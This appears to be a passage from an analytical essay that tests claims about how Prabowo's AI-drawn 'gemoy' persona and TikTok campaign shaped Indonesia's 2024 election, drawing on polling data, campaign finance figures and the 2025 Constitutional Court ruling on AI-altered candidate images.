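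| Group | 27 Oct–1 Nov 2023 | 28 Jan–4 Feb 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 or under | 52.4% | 65.3% | +12.9 |
| Aged 27–42 | 40.0% | 50.1% | +10.1 |
| Aged 43–58 | 32.0% | 47.0% | +15.0 |
| Aged 59 or over | 31.7% | 46.9% | +15.2 |
| Satisfied with Widodo | 40.9% | 57.8% | +16.9 |
| Dissatisfied with Widodo | 36.3% | 29.1% | −7.2 |

Young voters were already much more likely than other age groups to support Prabowo at the start, and this gap did not grow. That weakens the case that the campaign's TikTok videos won over young people in particular. The differences in how much each age group's support changed are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of the extra growth among the young that this explanation predicts. The gemoy persona may still have appealed to all ages, since it appeared on billboards as well as phones.

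Prabowo's lead among young voters appeared earlier in 2023. In February only 18.3 percent of the youngest group chose him, and by early October 47.3 percent did. The figure was 38.1 percent in mid-October and 52.4 percent at the end of the month, after he had picked the 36-year-old Gibran. Over the same two weeks his support barely changed in the other age groups. Gibran may not account for all of the 14-point rise, because the samples of young people were small and the mid-October figure may have been too low. These figures also don't rule out that the makeover started to work before the official campaign.

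The January figure of 71.6 percent, the highest youth result in the series, is also uncertain because the sample was small. RSIS reported it as 72 percent of people under 21, although the group included everyone up to 26.

Tapsell's larger claim is that gemoy made a feared man likeable, but polls suggest that most people already liked him. Indikator Politik Indonesia's face-to-face surveys found that 82.2 percent of respondents who knew of Prabowo liked him in August 2023, falling to 74.4 percent in mid-January. In its phone polls, he stayed at about 80 percent between November and January. His rivals fell further between August and January, Ganjar from 82.7 to 60.8 percent and Anies from 72.8 to 54.3 percent. So gemoy may have helped Prabowo stay popular while a bitter campaign damaged the others, but this is different from making a feared man likeable.

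### The debate clips

Muhtadi and Muslim make the most specific claim about TikTok's influence. They say Prabowo performed poorly in a presidential debate where Anies and Ganjar both attacked his record, but his social media team used clips of the debate to make his opponents look like bullies. They call this a turning point and report that he gained millions of new followers on Instagram and TikTok.

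Indikator Politik Indonesia's survey, which began three days after the debate of 7 January, offers some support for this. Among people who had watched the debate, 51.1 percent thought Anies's criticism was mostly about Prabowo as a person, not his policies as defence minister. Daily TikTok users were more likely to think so (58.7 percent) than people who never used it (42.7 percent). But daily Facebook users were just as likely (60.8 percent), and so were people aged 26 or under (61.6 percent), so TikTok may not have been the reason. Most respondents (57.6 percent) disapproved of candidates attacking each other at all, and these voters could have sympathised with Prabowo without seeing an edited clip.

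Prabowo's overall support rose from 45.8 to 48.6 percent between the surveys before and after the debate, which is too small a change to call a turning point with confidence. If the clips did matter, that is evidence of the influence of short video rather than AI, because they showed a real event.

### Widodo's backing

Tapsell writes that the most important factor for any candidate was the support of the president, Joko Widodo, not TikTok. In 2019 Prabowo had campaigned against Widodo and railed against an "evil elite in Jakarta". Five years later, with Widodo's son beside him, he thanked Widodo and promised to build on his work.

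Voters noticed Widodo's support for Prabowo. Just before Gibran joined the ticket, 33.5 percent of respondents thought Widodo favoured Prabowo and 40.7 percent thought he favoured Ganjar. About ten days later, 61.2 percent named Prabowo, and by early February 87.8 percent did. Widodo was a valuable ally, since 79.5 percent of respondents were satisfied with his performance. Indikator Politik Indonesia concluded that satisfaction with the president influenced people's choice more than debates, campaign outreach or controversies such as dynastic politics did.

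Voters satisfied with Widodo might have preferred Prabowo for some other reason, just as TikTok users might have, but the change over time strengthens the case that Widodo's support mattered. As people learned whom the president backed, Prabowo gained 16.9 points among those satisfied with Widodo and lost 7.2 among those who were not. An endorsement would explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions, while a cute cartoon offers no obvious reason. Few people are likely to have changed their opinion of Widodo to match their vote, because his approval rating rose only from about 76 to 80 percent over those months.

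Muhtadi and Muslim also conclude from the exit poll that approval of Widodo was the dominant factor and support from young voters the second. Before Widodo switched his support to Prabowo, Prabowo and Ganjar had shared the voters who wanted Widodo's programmes to continue. Ganjar's side then attacked Widodo for betraying it, and these voters followed him to Prabowo. Government aid seems to have helped Prabowo indirectly. Recipients were spread fairly evenly among the three candidates, but they approved of Widodo more, and people who approved of Widodo were more likely to support Prabowo.

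Muhtadi and Muslim also say that Prabowo's team used TikTok to "win over many young voters". Their exit poll supports the part about young voters, but they report no measure of TikTok use, so TikTok's role is an assumption. The same firm carried out the exit poll and the earlier surveys, so the poll does not independently confirm them.

Widodo's endorsement does not fully explain Prabowo's rise. Prabowo's popularity was growing before Gibran joined him, and it grew more steadily than Tapsell suggests when he writes that it rose "exponentially" after that. When the pollster asked about the three candidates without their running mates, Prabowo's support rose from 24.1 percent in February 2023 to 37.4 percent in mid-October and to 51.2 percent by early February 2024. About half of that gain came before Gibran joined the ticket and before the official campaign began.

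The reasons voters gave are also a problem for Tapsell's argument. In the February survey, 25.9 percent of Prabowo's supporters said they chose him mainly because he was firm and authoritative and had a military background. This was by far the most common answer, and it fits Prabowo's old image. Another 13 percent gave reasons connected with Widodo or his son. Only 1.1 percent chose him because he was kind, friendly or polite, a smaller share than among the supporters of Anies or Ganjar.

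People may not like to tell an interviewer that they are voting for someone because he is cute. The makeover could also have reassured people who liked a strong leader but had been uneasy about Prabowo, without giving them a reason to vote for him. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same voters through the campaign and record what they watched.

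## What does Tapsell say the campaign did to democratic accountability?

Tapsell also objects that, however many votes the gemoy campaign won, the persona helped Prabowo become president without answering hard questions about his past or his plans. Prabowo did avoid many such questions, but it is less clear that he needed the cartoon persona to do so.

### Interviews and debates

According to Tapsell, Prabowo avoided interviews with Indonesian journalists who might have asked difficult questions. During the campaign he gave a foreign outlet one interview, which Tapsell calls "meek". Al Jazeera published it as a question-and-answer transcript just before polling day.

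Prabowo also did not answer a human rights questionnaire that Human Rights Watch (2024) sent to all three candidates on 1 December 2023, despite repeated follow-ups. Anies and Ganjar both replied. Meiliana (2023) reported in *Rights group 'not surprised' Prabowo doesn't want to resolve past rights abuses* that Prabowo's written programme contained nothing on resolving past violations.

Prabowo did attend the televised debates, which Marcos had refused to do in the Philippines. Tapsell writes that Prabowo offered few policies there, regularly complimented his opponents and did his gemoy dance when the discussion became heated, which made the crowd laugh. For example, in the first debate, in December 2023, Anies and Ganjar spoke of dialogue and justice as ways to end the violence in Papua, and Prabowo said he agreed, according to Indoleft's *Amnesty slams Prabowo's response to presidential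 debate question on Papua* (2023).

His rivals were not much more specific that evening. Experts quoted in *Activists unconvinced of presidential candidates’ human rights promises at debate* (Suhenda, 2023) said all three candidates failed to address police and military impunity or the weak powers of the national human rights commission.

The debates also provided some of the scrutiny that Tapsell finds missing. In January, for example, Anies and Ganjar attacked Prabowo's record. Most voters disliked such attacks, which fits Tapsell's view that criticism had come to seem divisive, but their dislike could just as well have come from the bitter 2019 election.

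A candidate who leads by about 20 points has good reason to avoid risky interviews, whatever his image. Social media made them easier for Prabowo to avoid. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Indonesia's cyberspace entrenches oligarchic power* describes how he and Widodo used it to reach supporters without going through the news media, which had once controlled almost all political messages. The persona gave people something to watch and share while he stayed away from journalists.

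### Is dancing a form of participation?

Tapsell cites a kinder view of the dancing from two other scholars, Winata and Winarnita, who explain that dance and social media can help politicians stand out and encourage young people's creativity. He replies that this changes when professionals run the campaign instead of grassroots creators. Serious issues are then more likely to be, in a phrase he quotes, "buried under the frivolity of TikTok dances and pop music", and he thinks burying them is the main purpose.

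The history of the nickname partly supports Tapsell. Prawira and colleagues describe how internet users first called Prabowo gemoy as a joke, and his national campaign team then adopted the word as part of its official strategy.

The other candidates borrowed from popular culture too. In *Reflecting on the changing use of social media in political campaigns*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, Hurriyah and Inaya Rakhmani write that Anies ended a debate with a salute from the anime series *Attack on Titan*. Ganjar and his running mate, Mahfud, used the three-finger salute from *The Hunger Games*, and Ganjar posted videos made to look as if he was breakdancing. Both campaigns also took questions from the public, while Hurriyah and Rakhmani judge that Prabowo's social media campaign relied entirely on gimmicks and "politainment".

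Anies often chatted with viewers live on TikTok. K-pop fans formed a group called Aniesbubble to support him and raised money for video billboards and food trucks. The group grew out of conversations with the candidate and is a good example of young people's creativity in politics.

Amateur work can be hard to separate from professional campaigning. One X user drew Ganjar and Mahfud back to back beside a penguin, and Prawira and colleagues report that the candidates' team bought the picture and used it on a billboard. The professional campaign made the amateur's drawing famous. Whether a candidate also answers questions matters more for accountability than who first thought of a picture or a dance.

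### Why critics struggled

Tapsell argues that Indonesian civil society was not prepared for a cheerful campaign. His main example is the anti-hoax group Mafindo, whose mission of promoting a "positive" society and national stability sounds much like Prabowo's message.

This argument relies heavily on a mission statement. Mafindo could have criticised Prabowo for avoiding interviews without giving up its belief in a positive society. A bigger obstacle was that the cartoon contained no claim for Mafindo's fact-checkers to test. According to CSIS, Mafindo also works with the government on digital literacy. CSIS accuses the government of acting only against misinformation that threatens its own interests. Working with it could make it awkward for Mafindo to criticise the president's preferred candidate, though there is no evidence that Mafindo held back for this reason.

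The documentary *Dirty Vote* had a different problem, its timing. It made many factual claims about fraudulent election practices, but its makers put it on YouTube during the "cooling-off" period between the end of the official campaign on 10 February and the vote on the 14th. Indonesians are used to smear campaigns in the last days of an election, usually from a desperate candidate. Tapsell thinks the timing made it easy for voters to accept the Prabowo team's description of the film as slander, especially voters unwilling to sit through two hours of detailed explanation.

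An earlier release would have given people more time to check the claims. But it might not have changed the team's response, because a campaign that had asked Indonesians to stop slandering one another could call almost any accusation slander.

Under the hashtag #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images"), artists objected that AI pictures used artists' work without permission, a complaint that did not require proving anything false. Critics of Prabowo's campaign also called its images ugly and disrespectful to artists. Prawira and colleagues report that Ganjar stopped using AI-generated images in later material. So public pressure could influence a campaign's use of AI, but this protest was about how the pictures were made and did not address Prabowo's past.

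### Money and hidden contractors

Tapsell believes that toxic positivity turns elections into a contest over who can pay for the slickest show. He cites an estimate that Prabowo spent as much as 30 times what his rivals did in total. He gives no source for this figure, and none has been found.

The official figures are very different. Paat (2024) reports in *KPU reveals Ganjar spent twice as much campaign funds as Prabowo* that Ganjar declared spending about 507 billion rupiah ($32.5 million) and Prabowo about 208 billion. Anies declared 49 billion, according to MINA's *Campaign Fund Expenditures*. On these figures, Prabowo spent about four times as much as Anies but less than half as much as Ganjar, who finished last.

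But the official figures are hard to believe. KITLV's *The Price of Power*, a study of Indonesia's 2024 district elections, describes systematic under-reporting that has long made campaign finance records unreliable, so its researchers asked candidates to estimate each other's spending. By those estimates, the average winner of a district election spent 27.4 billion rupiah. If that is right, Anies declared less for his national campaign than two average district winners spent, and Prabowo declared less than eight of them spent.

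Other evidence suggests that Prabowo did spend heavily. A week before the vote, RSIS's *How Prabowo Subianto Is Closing In on the Indonesian Presidency* (2024) listed outspending his rivals among the reasons for his success. The Jakarta Post (2023) found in Meta's advertising records that he spent 8.67 billion rupiah on social media advertisements between August 2020 and October 2023, more than any other candidate. A supporters' group, Indonesia Adil Makmur, paid more than 70 percent of that. All of this spending came before the official campaign, so the candidates' campaign accounts probably leave it out.

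*Why do we need to know the flow of campaign funds?*, a page on the website kamubersihakupilih.id, gives the closest match to Tapsell's ratio. It lists about 171 billion rupiah for Prabowo and 6.8 billion for Anies, or 25 to 1. It is unclear who runs the site, and there is no evidence that Tapsell used it. Prabowo may well have outspent both rivals, but the figure of 30 times is not established.

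Tapsell draws on his own experience of studying campaigns to argue that they have become more secretive. Fifteen years ago, he writes, a candidate's social media team was a group of poorly paid students with laptops. They called themselves volunteers and were proud to say whom they worked for. Researchers could sit with them and watch what they posted. Today the money goes to outside contractors, including video makers, buzzer teams, AI specialists, influencers and public relations firms, some of them foreign. He says even finding out their names is now a challenge.

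Some of the people behind Prabowo's AI material were easy enough to find, because the artists who made the cartoons and the coordinator of his AI platform spoke to Reuters. CSIS points out that buzzer agencies often advertise openly on Instagram and shopping sites. It is harder to find out which politician is paying them and for which posts.

Indonesian law does little to help, because the Election Law defines campaigning as the work of candidates, parties and people they appoint. This definition may exclude influencers and supporters' groups that have no formal appointment. Remotivi, an Indonesian media research group, reports that participants in its discussions wanted a broader definition. They also complained that several agencies share responsibility for online campaigns under inconsistent rules, which leaves no clear legal basis for enforcement against much of this activity.

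### What the proposed remedies would have changed

Tapsell wants people to ask how information is made, whom it benefits and how it becomes knowledge. A billboard of the cartoon Prabowo carries the candidate's name, so it is easy to tell whom it benefits. The questions are more useful for an influencer's dance video, because viewers may not know that a campaign paid for it. But they are a way of thinking rather than a rule, and no one can answer them if contractors stay hidden.

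In the Fulcrum article, Jalli and Wihardja propose mandatory labels on AI-generated political content. Labels would have made little difference to gemoy, because people could already see that the pictures were artificial. The Suharto deepfake already carried a label. Labels are more useful for realistic material such as the advertisement with synthetic children. In December 2023 the communications ministry issued a circular that encouraged AI users to add watermarks, but Prawira and colleagues note that it was not binding.

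Jalli and Wihardja's other proposals would do more. They want rules for the whole supply chain, from the people who create content to those who spread it. Such rules could require campaigns to disclose their contractors and paid influencers, which would address Tapsell's complaint about secrecy. They also want researchers to have access to social media companies' data and algorithms, so that they could then study who saw the gemoy videos and whether those people changed their minds.

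AI companies' own limits were, as written, the strictest of these measures. Midjourney's terms banned its use for political campaigns, so the company could have stopped the cartoon by enforcing them. Duffy (2024), in *AI in Context*, argues that no AI company could fully enforce such a policy at the time, because companies could not foresee every use of their products and a ban could conflict with their need for revenue. When Duffy searched Google for Midjourney and political campaigns, the top results included advertisements for services that would help people use Midjourney in campaigns.

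Even with perfect enforcement, Prabowo's team might just have switched to another program or a human illustrator. Duffy also points out that many people see nothing wrong with a cartoon of a candidate, which makes it hard to write a rule that people everywhere would accept.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

On 2 January 2025, almost a year after the vote, Indonesia's Constitutional Court restricted AI-altered images of candidates. Gugum Ridho Putra, the lawyer who warned about the Suharto deepfake, had brought the case in November 2023, the day before the official campaign opened. He wanted the judges to ban digitally manipulated pictures and voices of candidates, or at least require labels.

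The Election Law allows candidates to campaign on their "self-image" as well as their programmes. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), candidates must now use original and recent pictures of themselves that have not been "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI. The judges based this rule on voters' right to truthful information and the constitutional requirement that elections be honest.

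Part of the judges' reasoning is close to Tapsell's, because it treats likeability itself as a possible source of harm. They argued that excessive manipulation of images can make voters like a candidate more and feel more loyal to him, and so harm their ability to choose well. But the judges also described such images as false information, and Tapsell does not describe gemoy that way.

It is unclear whether the ruling would ban the cartoon. Read literally, it probably would, because a chubby figure with huge round eyes is not an original picture of Prabowo. The full judgment, the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, also says that pictures should match a candidate's real condition. But Gugum had complained about manipulated images that pass for authentic ones, and nobody could mistake the cartoon for a photograph. The Court's summary neither defines "excessively"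 nor mentions cartoons.

The ruling has other gaps. It covers pictures but not voices, sets no penalty of its own and leaves labelling to lawmakers. Its limit on manipulation applies only to AI, although older methods can also change how voters see a candidate. Gugum's petition cited a 1987 study by Shawn Rosenberg and Patrick McCafferty, which found that people judged the same candidate more or less fit for office depending on the camera angle and expression in the photograph they saw.

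The judges rejected another of Gugum's requests, to stop presidents and other officials from campaigning for close relatives. They held that officials have a right to take part in politics if they do not abuse their positions. This part of the decision may matter more for accountability than the rule on pictures, because the polls suggest that Widodo's support helped Prabowo more than the persona did. Restricting AI images also would not have stopped Widodo from using his control of state institutions to reduce the vote for Ganjar, mainly in Central and East Java, as ANU Reporter says he did.

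The law still has large gaps. Hadi and Gandryani (2025), writing in the Indonesian parliament's law journal, called for a law on AI and a revised Election Law to guide the election authorities. Irvan and Setiawan (2026), in *Criminalization Policy of Deepfake in Indonesian Elections*, found that Indonesia still had no specific law on deepfakes. In June 2026 a member of the election supervisory agency said enforcement had to adapt to AI (Literasi Hukum, 2026).

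### After Prabowo took office

Tapsell writes that Prabowo dropped the cuddly grandfather persona soon after becoming president on 20 October 2024. Within days he was stressing "discipline" at a boot camp for his new government, where ministers wore military uniforms and saluted on parade. Tapsell sees this as a return to the leadership style Prabowo had always preferred. Not all of his voters would have been surprised, since many had chosen him for his firmness and military background.

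More conventional disinformation has since appeared in Indonesian politics. In 2026 a group of media organisations investigated claims that foreigners were behind the large protests of 2025, and instead found what appeared to be an anti-Western disinformation campaign, according to Lai (2026) in *Media probe reveals disinformation behind ‘foreign-backed’ 2025 protests*. Claims of foreign backing can discredit protesters by suggesting that outsiders are behind their anger.

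In November 2026, The Star's *What the mass purge of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels says* reported that Google had removed thousands of YouTube channels linked to Indonesia, including some that promoted the government. Indonesia asked Google for an explanation, and the company reportedly acknowledged that it had not explained its findings well enough.

Neither case shows that the 2024 campaign caused what came later. Buzzers were already attacking government critics under Widodo, and CSIS says they portrayed anti-corruption investigators as Muslim fundamentalists. The same buzzer industry could have produced the later material even if Prabowo had not used a cartoon version of himself in the campaign.
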